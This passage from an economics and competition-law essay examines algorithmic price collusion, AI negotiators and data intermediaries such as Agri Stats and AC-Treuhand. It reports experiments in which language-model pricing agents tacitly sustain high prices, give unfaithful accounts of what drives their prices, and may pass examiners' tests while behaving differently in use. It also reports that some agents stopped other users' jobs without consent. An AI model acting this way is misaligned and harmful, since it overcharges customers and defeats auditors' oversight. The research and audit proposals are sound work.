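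A regulator who required competitors to use different models therefore couldn't be sure that prices would fall. Mixing models from four suppliers might bring prices close to the competitive level, but mixing models from two might raise them. The ranking of models will also change with each new release, and Lee tested only the cheapest ones.

### What the language models answer

The objection about speed largely doesn't apply to language-model agents. They reached high prices within a few hundred periods at most, and in Lee's experiment, most markets that settled did so within the first 30. If shops changed prices daily, 30 periods would take a month.

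These experiments do not answer the objection about simple markets, since Fish, Lee and Keppo all used a few firms with stable costs and demand that changed little or not at all. Prices remained high when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and gave one firm a better product, but that market was still much simpler than the ones landlords and hotels face.

Outcomes also still depend on settings, though the important ones are now the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. These may be harder to regulate than a learning rate, because a harmless-looking sentence in a prompt can change prices, and the merchant who wrote it may not realize it.

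The evidence is mixed on whether the high prices reflect a failure to learn. When GPT-4 had no competitor, it found the monopoly price in all three runs, so it could work out a profitable price from its own sales. Keppo and colleagues found that two agents with short horizons priced competitively, while two with long horizons did not. An agent that could not find the best price should have failed with either horizon.

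But some of Lee's markets look much more like failure. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. Yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome. Retaliation was also rare once prices had settled. When a competitor newly undercut them, Gemini firms cut their own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude firms only 18 percent. If the other three firms charged the monopoly price, a firm that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34. Many of these high prices may have lasted because no agent tried undercutting them, so a better pricing program could bring them down. Whatever the reason for the high prices, customers would pay too much while they lasted.

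An investigator also cannot reliably identify collusion by reading what the agents write. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the reasoning of nine language models with what statistically drove their prices. With three firms in the market, GPT-5's written reasoning matched its behaviour best, yet it still charged more than the competitive price. The most collusive model accurately reported that it meant to cooperate but gave a poor account of what influenced its prices. An investigator could have detected that intention from the model's reasoning, so the findings support Lee and Park's more limited conclusion that reading the reasoning is not enough by itself. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents wrote about collusion more often than Gemini or Claude agents did, although DeepSeek's markets were much more competitive.

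### Sellers who share a dashboard

In the experiment closest to a hub, reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people built pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on the tools that online sellers use. Each participant chose a starting price and decided how the program should react after winning or losing the last sale, for example by matching the competitor's price or going 1 lower. Two participants' programs then competed for 50 periods, taking turns to change their prices, which could be any whole number from 2 to 10. Production cost nothing. In each period, the seller with the lower price made the only sale, with ties broken at random.

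Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could ask a language model for advice, and some could choose from ready-made rules. Vendors of real pricing tools offer all three. Most of the variations raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a tit-for-tat rule, which cuts the price after a competitor does and otherwise cooperates. Adding advice from a language model did not raise prices further. Prices were higher mainly because participants started with higher prices and chose gentler rules.

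Such a rule works like the price-matching programs in the two-firm example. If both sellers keep their price at 10, each can expect to earn 250 over the game, while a seller who immediately cuts to 9 and is matched from the next period on can expect only 229.50.

The dashboard's designer influences both sellers, so it counts as a shared intermediary under the definition used here. But this hub is much weaker than RealPage because it collects no confidential data, does not calculate either seller's price, and leaves the sellers free to build a different rule. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of common advice and defaults. A vendor might have its own reasons to supply them. A platform that takes a commission on each sale earns more when prices are higher, and a software company may keep its clients longer if they avoid price wars.

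Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models build the rules without people. Models that reason before they answer set substantially higher prices than the human participants, often by choosing tit-for-tat, while models without that ability tended to undercut each other. Better reasoning may therefore make high prices more likely, at least in this market.

### Auditing a program from its own records

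A regulator could try to catch such programs by reading their code, but this is expensive, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little when the program is a neural network. Clark and Ershov propose testing programs in simulated markets, but a program may behave well on an examiner's test inputs and differently in actual use. Hartline and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which passed emissions tests they would have failed on the road.

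One proposal is to audit the data that a program records while it is setting real prices. For each price the program has charged, the auditor calculates how much more the firm would have earned by charging a different price on all those occasions, with its competitors' prices unchanged. This lost profit is called the program's regret. A program that competes well should have little regret because it has already found a price close to the best one, while a program that keeps its price high when a cut would be profitable will have a lot of regret.

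The auditor needs to know what would have happened at prices the program rarely charged, so the program must occasionally charge other prices at random and record how likely it was to choose each one. If it had a one in fifty chance of charging 3.75 each day, the auditor multiplies the profit from each day it charged 3.75 by fifty to estimate what that price would have earned if charged every day. Hartline and colleagues show that a good program can collect this information without losing much profit.

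In the two-firm example, a firm that keeps charging 5 while its competitor does the same has a regret of 3.1 per period, because it earns 25 and could have earned 28.1 by charging 3.75. It would fail the audit even if the threat of punishment made 5 its best long-run choice. The audit doesn't require data from the competitor, so an honest firm can pass whatever its competitors do. Hotels that all raise their prices on busy weekdays would also pass, since higher demand makes a higher price the best one.

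The test has two gaps. First, the auditor may not know the firm's costs. A price of 5 would be the best response to a competitor's 5 if each unit cost 2.50 to produce. If the auditor considers 2.50 a plausible cost, the firm passes even if its real cost is zero. Second, a firm can pass by ignoring information that would have led it to a lower price. Hartline and colleagues accept these gaps, arguing that a regulator cannot know what a seller is thinking.

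A hub could be easier to audit than a single firm because the platform can record any costs that clients enter into its pricing tool. A regulator could then require the recommended prices to be competitive given those costs. This would help if clients reported their costs honestly.

Failing the audit would not prove an agreement, because a program that had learned badly could also fail. The GPT-5 nano agents that drifted above the monopoly price probably would have failed. Hartline and colleagues would forbid such programs anyway, since a firm loses little by replacing a program that sets poor prices. Current American law does not go that far, because section 1 requires an agreement. The audit would be most useful as a condition for using or selling a pricing program, or as a term in a settlement like RealPage's.

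### Several hubs in one market

The competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke have argued that encouraging other hubs to compete with a dangerous one may not restore competition. Hubs compete for clients, and clients want higher profits, so a landlord choosing between two rent programs will not prefer the one that saves tenants money.

The two-firm example can be extended to four firms, each selling 10 − 2p + r units, where r is now the average price of its three competitors. If each firm sets its own price, all four charge 3.33, as before. If one hub sets all four prices to maximise joint profit, they charge 5. If two hubs serve two firms each, and each hub maximises only its own clients' joint profit, they charge 3.75. Splitting the hub removes three quarters of the price increase, but buyers still pay more than if the firms acted independently.

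Calder-Wang and Kim similarly estimate that, with each of RealPage's two programs coordinating only its own users, the effect on rents was less than half what it would have been if both groups had been coordinated together.

The price of 3.75 also depends on the two hubs competing with each other, which the experiments suggest they might not always do. When two hubs serve two clients each, two programs set prices instead of four. In Calvano's market, two programs achieved a profit gain of 0.85, while four achieved 0.56. If the hubs' programs learned not to undercut each other, the price could rise from 3.75 towards 5 even if the companies running them had no contact.

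Competing hubs can still help. A firm that dislikes one hub's recommendations can switch to another, and a hub with a very different method may disrupt its competitor's prices, as the Q-learning programs did when they faced language models. Lee's pairing of Gemini and Claude suggests that such disruption isn't reliable. None of these experiments put two hubs in the same market, so it is untested how much competition between hubs would protect buyers.

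## One negotiator acting for several rivals

In most of the pricing experiments, each firm had its own program, and prices stayed high only while the programs avoided undercutting each other. Rivals can avoid relying on that restraint by using a common agent, which is one agent who makes decisions for several principals with conflicting interests. This arrangement is much older than AI. In 1972, agents and brokers handled more than $85 billion of America's $695 billion wholesale trade, according to census figures cited in *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986).

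### How separate contracts lead to a joint price

Firms that share a marketing agent can end up charging what a cartel would, even if each hires the agent on its own and never discusses prices with the others. *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1985) showed this in a model where firms separately choose their agents, prices and commissions.

The way the agent is paid explains much of this. In the two-firm example, suppose each firm hires its own agent for 10 percent of its profit. Each agent earns the most by maximising its own client's profit, and both set a price of 3.33. If both firms hire the same agent on the same terms, that agent earns 10 percent of their combined profit. That profit is 44.4 when both charge 3.33 and 50 when both charge 5, so the agent picks 5 for each. Cutting one client's price to 3.75 would lower the combined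 profit to 46.9 and reduce the agent's commission.

One weakness of a percentage commission is that a firm can pay for better treatment. If one firm raises its rate to 20 percent while the other stays at 10, the agent earns the most by charging 4.78 for the first firm's product and 6.09 for the other's. After commission, the first firm keeps about 25 instead of 22.5, and its rival keeps 14.3.

Firms can avoid this with a different contract, which Rey and Vergé (2008), in *Resale Price Maintenance and Interlocking Relationships*, describe. Each firm supplies the agent at cost and charges a fixed fee. In the example it works as follows:

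1. Firm A supplies its product at cost, which is zero, for a fee of 25. The agent keeps whatever customers pay for it.
2. The agent now loses money whenever firm B's product takes customers from A's. It will accept B's terms only if they leave it enough to pay A.
3. The most B can collect is therefore the combined profit on both products minus 25.
4. B wants that combined profit to be as large as possible, which means a price of 5 for both products. If B insisted on selling at 3.75, the total would be 46.9 and B could collect only 21.9.
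5. A faces the same calculation, so both firms supply at cost and collect 25 each.

Undercutting is profitable in an ordinary market because the rival bears the loss. When rivals share an agent, the agent bears that loss and passes it back to the firm that wants to undercut. Neither firm has to detect cheating or threaten to retaliate, so collusion doesn't depend on the firms being patient or dealing with each other repeatedly.

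A court looking for a rim, meaning an agreement among the rivals themselves, would find two separate contracts with ordinary terms. But the firms would lack one defence that helped the Las Vegas hotels, which was that the hotels had kept the right to set their own prices.

### What the result needs

The agent must control the sale of all the competing products for fixed fees alone to keep prices at the monopoly level. Rey and Vergé show that these fees are not enough when two competing shops each sell both brands. The manufacturers can restore monopoly prices by also dictating what the shops charge, again through separate contracts.

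The agent must also have no reason to drop a client. In *Oligopolistic competition as a common agency game*, d'Aspremont and Dos Santos Ferreira (2010) emphasise that the firms can coordinate because the agent accepts or refuses all their offers together. Suppose the agent could drop B, and B had no other way to sell. The agent would earn 37.5 from A's product alone, so neither firm could charge a fee above 12.5, and each would prefer to hire its own agent. But if B could sell elsewhere, an agent that dropped B would have to compete with it. The agent would then earn 22.2, less than the 25 it would owe A, so it would keep both clients.

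Bernheim and Whinston's 1986 paper covers agents of any kind, including those whose actions the principals cannot see. The principals can reach their joint optimum without cooperating if the agent doesn't mind risk, doesn't care which action it takes, or already prefers the action that is best for them jointly. They generally can't if the agent is risk-averse and they can't observe its effort. Each principal then gets only part of the benefit from paying for more effort, so together they tend to pay for too little. A pricing program has no personal stake in the price and doesn't tire, so it fits the conditions for reaching the joint optimum better than a human salesperson does.

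The 1985 model also leaves out economies of scale and private information. It shows that collusion is a possible outcome, but there may be others. In d'Aspremont and Dos Santos Ferreira's version, where the common agent is a typical consumer, outcomes range from full competition to collusion, and collusion is not always sustainable.

### Evidence from online advertising

Advertisers bid for places beside Google's search results, and many leave the bidding to specialised agencies that may also represent their competitors. This can lower prices. Suppose one place is for sale, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $3. If they bid separately, the first wins and pays $8. If one agency represents the first two, it can bid less than $3 for the second, and the first then wins and pays $3.

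In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2017) analyse how delegating bids to a common agency can produce this kind of collusion. Real auctions sell several ad slots at once, and Decarolis and Rovigatti explain that an agency's lowering of one bid can lead advertisers outside the agency to lower theirs too.

*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) uses data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to estimate that the average increase in concentration from mergers among the intermediaries cut Google's revenue by about 11 percent. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, the estimate ignores anything platforms might do to recover the lost revenue.

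The clients in this market were buyers, and the seller that lost revenue was very powerful. The study is still the best evidence that a common agent can shift prices in its clients' favour in practice, though it does not show whether the clients wanted their agency to coordinate them.

### When one agent for everyone works better

Serving everyone through one agent can also prevent waste. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They ran five models through 77 scenarios in four settings where people had to share something scarce:

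- researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs
- programmers needed their fixes merged into shared software before a deadline
- urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic
- groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking

The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in these teams could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the clinic also rebooked the patient who lost a place.

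| Setting | One agent for everyone (Opus / Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software merges | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the joint orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

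The teams' trouble with the computing budget had little to do with greed. Larger teams used more computing on jobs that never finished, and many of their agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did harm other agents' users, though, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The group usually scored higher in those runs, so a good group score doesn't mean that individual users were treated well.

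The groups did not always need a single agent. In the clinic, instructions that included a ban on fobbing off urgent patients raised the teams' success rate to 95 percent for Opus and 92 percent for Sonnet, higher than the single agent's. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped with the computing budget.

When a researcher gives up computing time, someone else can use it for a more urgent job. Similarly, when a firm in the two-firm example raises its price by 1, its rival gains a sale. Separate agents have little reason to count this benefit to others, but a common agent counts all of it, which makes it as good at raising prices as at sharing a budget. The clinic's measure of success included the patient who lost a place, but a sellers' agent has no such reason to consider buyers, because their loss when both firms raise prices to 5 does not reduce its commission.

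### AI mediators between buyer and seller

A mediator also serves parties with conflicting interests and may learn both sides' secrets. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an AI mediator with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In some pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after they had agreed on a deal, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted.

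Both sides accepted the mediator's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposed price matched the original in 73 pairs and was lower in the other two. The mediator added terms the negotiators had mostly left out, such as payment dates and help with the transfer. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in pairs without the mediator.

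The timing encouraged candour. A buyer with an urgent deadline would normally hide it for fear of a higher price, but can reveal it once the price is settled and get a faster transfer. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention may account for some of the satisfaction, since the other pairs were not interviewed. They also used only one low-stakes scenario and did not measure whether the new terms had any value in practice.

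The evidence on angry disputes is weaker. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play a seller arguing with a customer over a basketball jersey. An AI model played the customer, and each dispute had an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators, and the sellers' messages became less negative after it spoke. But 47 percent of its disputes ended without a deal, compared with 58 percent for human mediators and 54 percent with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI's advantage over human mediators in finding joint gains was not quite statistically significant.

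In these experiments, a bad deal would have hurt the mediator's own clients, who could reject it. When several sellers share an agent, a bad deal would hurt their customers, who are not the agent's clients. Each customer can refuse to buy, but if the agent controls all the competing products, the customer cannot switch to a cheaper rival.

A mediator could gradually take on the other role. If one company mediated thousands of sales of similar goods, it would learn what many competing sellers were willing to accept. Settling the price first protects the buyer in that sale, but the company could still use what it learned when it mediates the next one.

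### One provider on both sides of a bargain

A company can also supply a separate agent to each side. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees and did not consult them after bargaining began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it randomly assigned employees either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less; the average price was about $20. So the agents did not behave like a single negotiator, even though one company had supplied them all. But employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so a provider could give some clients a worse negotiator without their noticing. The experiment was a pilot with volunteers from one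 office, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive.

Two copies of the same model can split the gains from trade unequally. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a GPT-5.2 buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller got only 37.9 percent of those gains. If all buyers and sellers used the same model, a tendency like this could favour one side across a whole market.

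None of these experiments had one AI negotiator represent several competing sellers against their customers. The argument that such a negotiator would raise prices is based on the common agency models, the advertising study and the pricing experiments.

### Loyalty instructions and separate copies

A provider's instruction to be loyal to each client would not protect customers. In the two-firm example, both clients earn more at a price of 5 than at 3.33, so an agent loyal to both would choose 5. Loyalty only stops the agent from sacrificing one client for another. An instruction that protected customers would tell the agent to find each client's best price while treating the rival's price as fixed, which would give 3.33. But an agent that sets both prices would then have to ignore what it knows about its own next decision.

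Instructions also vary in how well they work. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. Paliskara and colleagues found that rules against overriding other users' choices improved the joint orders and bookings, but some agents still broke them. The clinic instructions worked much better, perhaps because they told each agent exactly what to do. An instruction to "be loyal" is vaguer, and a client would struggle to check whether the agent obeyed it.

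Another proposed safeguard is to give each client a separate instance, a copy of the model that cannot see the other clients' conversations. This removes information that, as Keppo and colleagues point out, an agent needs to detect undercutting reliably. Separate copies also often fail to coordinate. In the computing-budget setting, teams that could not communicate achieved only 7 percent of the best possible value with Opus and 2 percent with Sonnet.

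Copies of the same model can make the same choice without communicating. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to one of two facilities. They received identical prompts, including a record that facility A had just completed a job after earlier being reported to have no capacity. In all 24 trials with Anthropic's Haiku model, every agent chose A, which could complete only six of the nine jobs, and B went unused.

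Making the same choice hurt these agents because the task required them to split up, but competing sellers can all gain if they all choose a high price. Lee notes that research on algorithmic collusion has almost exclusively studied markets where every firm runs the same algorithm. Much of the evidence that programs can raise prices on their own therefore comes from separate copies of one algorithm, so giving each firm its own copy cannot by itself protect customers.

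Separating clients' accounts also leaves the provider in control of the model behind every copy. The provider could train that model on all its clients' results, or reward it for raising their combined profit, without giving any copy access to another's conversations. A client or regulator would need to check the training data, the training objective and the provider's fees, as well as the separation between accounts.

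Bernheim and Whinston observed in 1986 that many manufacturers' agents refused to represent two directly competing products. An AI provider could adopt this simpler safeguard for negotiation, but if only a few companies offered comparably capable models, some rivals would have to use a weaker negotiator or none.

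## Agri Stats and AC-Treuhand: intermediaries that reported and checked

A common agent makes decisions for its clients, but an intermediary can also influence competing firms by collecting their figures, checking them and reporting back, while leaving every decision to the firms. Agri Stats, an Indiana data company, did this for American meat processors, and AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, did it for European chemical producers. Neither supplied a program that calculated its clients' prices, so both are closer than RealPage to a verifier, an intermediary that checks whether parties keep a commitment and reports the result. Agri Stats fits this description less closely, because the American government alleged that its staff also urged processors to charge more.

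### What meat processors submitted

The Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats under section 1. *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), in the Federal Register, contains their complaint and the settlement terms. Agri Stats settled before trial, so no court has decided whether the complaint is accurate.

According to the complaint, processors gave Agri Stats a "direct download of general ledgers and internal reports". A specialist spent two to three weeks connecting each new client's accounts. The data included every sale, with the customer, product, amount and price, along with wages, feed costs and the number of breeding chicks on the client's farms. Subscribers accounted for at least 90 percent of American sales of broilers (chickens raised for meat), at least 80 percent of pork and about 90 percent of turkey.

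Agri Stats audited these figures and converted them to common categories. It told clients in a presentation that its information was more trustworthy than what a competitor might tell them directly. Under a policy called "give-to-get", a processor had to submit complete data for all its plants to receive the reports. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocers, restaurants, farmers or workers.

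Harrington's point that a firm may share data whether or not its competitors do is much weaker here, because a comparison with competitors is worthless unless they take part. To persuade Tyson to submit data for all its pork plants, Agri Stats promised to bring in JBS and Hormel, and both joined within the year.

### What the reports gave back

Agri Stats sorted meat by cut, trim, weight, packaging and method of preservation. For each product, a processor could see its own average price, the national average, the average among the most expensive quarter of sales, and its rank, with the highest price first. One report on chilled, marinated chicken drumsticks ranked a processor seventh of eight sellers and estimated the revenue it had lost by charging less than the average. Weekly reports used figures 6 to 13 days old, and monthly reports used figures 30 to 60 days old.

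A processor ranked seventh could raise its price without much fear that customers would find a cheaper supplier. The reports did not estimate how much the processor could earn by cutting its price and selling more. Executives at Smithfield and Tyson testified that they knew of no case in which their sales staff used the reports to lower a price.

Other reports covered each plant's production. Breeding chicks start to lay about six months after a processor places them on a farm, so a count of new chicks helps predict how much chicken will reach the market. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that the company had no reason to expand, because he had learned from Agri Stats data "that nobody's going to ramp up."

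Agri Stats' account managers also visited clients and pointed out products and customers to target for price increases. A Smithfield executive summed up Agri Stats' advice as "Just raise your price." In 2016 an account manager emailed Cargill the gaps between its ground turkey prices and those of competing suppliers at three named grocery chains.

Such comparisons also have legitimate uses. A processor that learns it spends more on feed than similar plants do can look for the reason. Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) reports the company's response to the lawsuit, that its reports helped producers expand output and cut costs. That defence applies much better to the feed reports than to a ranking that puts the highest price first.

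### How processors traced anonymous figures

The production reports identified plants by line number instead of name. But Agri Stats listed the participating companies and plants at the front, and an industry insider could often recognise a plant from an unusual feature of its operations. Because Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, someone at Tyson who had identified a plant on one page could search for the same figure elsewhere and find the rest of the plant's data.

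Tyson's staff met regularly for what they called the "naming process". A Butterball employee claimed to be able to identify the companies in one turkey ranking "with 100% certainty". The complaint alleges that processors told Agri Stats about this over the years and that it did nothing to stop them.

Averages can also reveal a competitor's figures. Agri Stats sometimes reported an average for a product that only two processors sold. If one of them sold 100 pounds at $2.00 a pound, and the report gave total sales of 300 pounds at an average of $2.20, that processor could subtract its own $200 from the total revenue of $660. Its competitor must have sold the other 200 pounds for $460, or $2.30 a pound. *Information exchange in cartels* describes a 1999 decision in which Japan's competition authority refused to let titanium sponge producers exchange even their combined figures, because there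 were only two of them.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Governments usually treat an exchange of information as evidence that competitors have agreed on prices. In the Agri Stats case, the government challenged the exchange itself, which WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) calls a rare theory for the competition agencies to pursue. The government therefore had to show that the exchange harmed competition, but not that the processors had agreed to raise prices.

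Its economist, Marc Rysman, found that broiler processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price Agri Stats showed to be low as to cut one it showed to be high. In a competitive market, he would expect increases and cuts to be about equally likely in those situations. Rysman also estimated that pork prices fell up to 14.7 percent, and turkey prices up to 13.6 percent, when processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose more than 20 percent after Agri Stats began a bacon report and fell about 8.6 percent after the report ended.

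Other causes may explain the pork and turkey estimates. Agri Stats paused those reports around late 2019 because private plaintiffs were suing over them, and the lawsuits alone may have led processors to price more cautiously. The pandemic also disrupted meat production soon afterwards. Rysman accounted for other influences on prices, but a trial would have tested how well. The bacon result is harder to attribute to other causes, since prices moved one way when the report started and the other way when it stopped.

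In February 2026 Judge John Tunheim declined to decide the case without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The trial was due to begin on May 18, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (2026), but the parties filed a settlement on May 7. Agri Stats admitted nothing and agreed to pay the states $350,000, a sum set out in a separate order published by the same office. The judge must still approve the final judgment after a public comment period, but an interim order has bound Agri Stats to the terms since May 18.

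| Earlier practice | New requirement |
|---|---|
| Detailed comparisons of processors' prices | Agri Stats must stop issuing them |
| Figures for single plants and companies | Only totals and averages, apart from narrow exceptions such as some feed data |
| Lists of participants, rankings, and counts of contributors | Agri Stats may not publish any of them |
| Averages from as few as two processors | At least three processors, none supplying more than 70 percent of the data, in reports that cover half or more of national sales |
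| Figures as little as 6 days old | At least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days after any production decision |
| Reports for processors only | Anyone in the United States can buy most reports, for no more than single-plant processors pay on average |

The judgment lasts ten years, and a monitor will check compliance for up to seven. Agri Stats can still use sales data to calculate profit figures, but the data must not name customers, and account managers must not have access to the data. Its subsidiary, Express Markets, may keep selling data on national average chicken prices, which grocers and restaurants can also buy.

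The settlement's text forbids Agri Stats from continuing its sales reports. The American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, wrongly objects in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* that the settlement allows them. A critic named Hepner, quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, makes the better objection that processors could avoid the restrictions by publishing more of their data themselves.

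The limits on averages and on the age of data also leave gaps. If three processors supply 70, 29 and 1 percent of the data, the second can subtract its own figures and get an average in which the largest accounts for almost 99 percent. This could matter in a specialised report, but much less in a national average for broilers, which more than 20 companies produce. A 90-day-old count of breeding chicks is still published about three months before those chicks lay their first eggs. Agri Stats can no longer show which company is expanding, but an industry total may be enough to reassure a processor that no company is. The delay is far shorter than the year that RealPage must wait before training its models on competitors' data.

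### AC-Treuhand and the chemical cartels

Heat stabilisers keep plastics from breaking down when heated. Between 1987 and 2000, European producers of two types fixed prices, divided up customers and set each other sales quotas. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) describes AC-Treuhand's role from December 1993. The firm organised meetings and took an active part in them, collected the producers' sales data and shared it with the group, offered to mediate when tensions arose, and encouraged compromises. The producers paid it for this. Many of the meetings took place at its Zurich offices, according to PYMNTS.

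The firm's general services also included auditing clients' reported figures at their premises. A quota cartel needs such checks because a member that sells too much has reason to hide it. Suppose three producers agree to sell 500, 300 and 200 tonnes, and the second sells 340 but reports its quota of 300. An auditor who compares the report with the invoices will find the other 40 tonnes, and the group can then demand that the second producer sell less next year. A mediator who settles the dispute also makes the others less likely to retaliate with a price war that ends the cartel.

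Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, say that AC-Treuhand also recommended prices and market allocations. The Court's judgment mentions no such recommendations, and the Court did not need them to find the firm liable.

Under European rules, a company that leads a cartel risks losing the chance of immunity if it later confesses. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) gives this as the reason the producers hired an outsider to supervise instead of having one of their own do it. One member did confess, which the outsider could not prevent.

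The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand in 2009. The firm argued that the law forbids competitors to restrict their own conduct, and that it had no conduct to restrict because it sold no stabilisers and did no business in neighbouring markets. It said it had merely supplied services under separate contracts. It also argued that no court had ever held a consultancy liable for this, so it could not have known it was breaking the law. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Wahl, agreed that such a firm was not liable, as Mondaq's *Advocate General Wahl issues opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* explains.

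The Court disagreed. The wording of the European prohibition does not limit it to firms active in the affected market, and such a limit would let a consultancy help a cartel with impunity. AC-Treuhand also met the test of intent and knowledge that the European guidelines now set for intermediaries, because its contracts existed to help the producers negotiate and monitor their cartel, and it knew that. The Court also rejected the argument about lack of warning, noting that the Commission had already found against a consultancy in a 1980 case about Italian glass and that a professional firm should have taken legal advice.

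AC-Treuhand had to pay two fines of €174,000 each. K&L Gates' *CJEU Sends Clear Warning to "Cartel Facilitators"* puts all companies' fines at €173 million in total, so AC-Treuhand's share was about 0.2 percent. Cartel fines normally depend on sales of the affected product, and AC-Treuhand had no such sales. It asked the Court to base the fines on its fees, but the Court accepted a lump sum because the fees did not reflect the cartel's economic importance. In an earlier organic peroxides case, the Commission had imposed only a symbolic fine. According to Wolters Kluwer's *EU's highest court confirms liability of cartel facilitators*, AC-Treuhand or its predecessor, Fides Trust, assisted cartels in numerous cases, which suggests that the work had paid well enough to be worth the risk.

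### When a cartel wants less information

An intermediary that returns less information does not necessarily make collusion harder. Economists have usually assumed that competitors collude more easily when they can see more of each other's conduct, but *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes several European cartels that chose to share very little. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Producers of plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene reported to trusted intermediaries that returned only combined figures. It is hard to explain this caution as an attempt to obey the law, because the cartels were plainly illegal.

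Sugaya and Wolitzky explain this by distinguishing three effects of information. Information strengthens a cartel by helping members detect cheating and adapt their prices to the market, but weakens it by showing each member when and how cheating would be most profitable.

This example shows how the last effect can dominate. Two firms with no production costs each have a home region and agree to stay out of the other's. At a price of p, buyers in a region take 4 − p units when demand is weak and 8 − p when it is strong, with equal probability. The home firm knows the state of demand and charges 2 when it is weak and 4 when it is strong, earning 4 or 16, an average of 10. The other firm could enter and win the whole region by charging slightly less. But the home firm would notice, and the two would then compete until neither made a profit in either region.

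If an intermediary reports demand in both regions, an invader can wait for a strong period, charge just under 4 and earn almost 16. Without the report, it can expect only 8, because a price just under 4 wins customers only when demand is strong, while a price just under 2 always wins them but earns 12 in strong periods and 4 in weak ones.

After an invasion, the invader loses its average profit of 10 in every later period. This loss deters it from taking 16 only if its discount factor is at least 16/26, or 0.62. A discount factor of 8/18, or 0.44, is enough to deter it from taking 8. Firms whose discount factor lies between those figures can keep their agreement only if they don't receive the report.

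The result depends on invasions being easy to notice without any data. In the quota example, where the producers sell in the same market, the first and third could infer from a total of 1,040 tonnes that someone had sold 40 tonnes too many, but not who. Individual figures would be more useful to them. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that full transparency is best for colluding firms in some markets, including those with linear demand and differentiated products, like the earlier two-firm example.

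Their 2026 paper examines what an intermediary should disclose if it knows more about demand than its clients and wants to maximise their joint profit. In the main model, the intermediary reports the exact level of demand when demand is low, but above a certain level it reveals only that demand is high. Firms gain most from undercutting each other when demand is highest, and the vaguer reports keep them from recognising those periods.

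With the same numbers, suppose that both firms now sell an identical product in one region, split the sales if they charge the same price, and have a discount factor of 0.55. If they know when demand is strong, they cannot sustain a price of 4 in those periods, because either could undercut the other and earn about 16 instead of 8. The highest price that neither would undercut then is about 0.88, and their joint profit averages 5.1 over strong and weak periods. If they know nothing about demand, they can charge 3 all the time and earn an average joint profit of 9. Buyers pay more in every period because the firms know less. More patient firms would do better with full information, as *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) also predicts.

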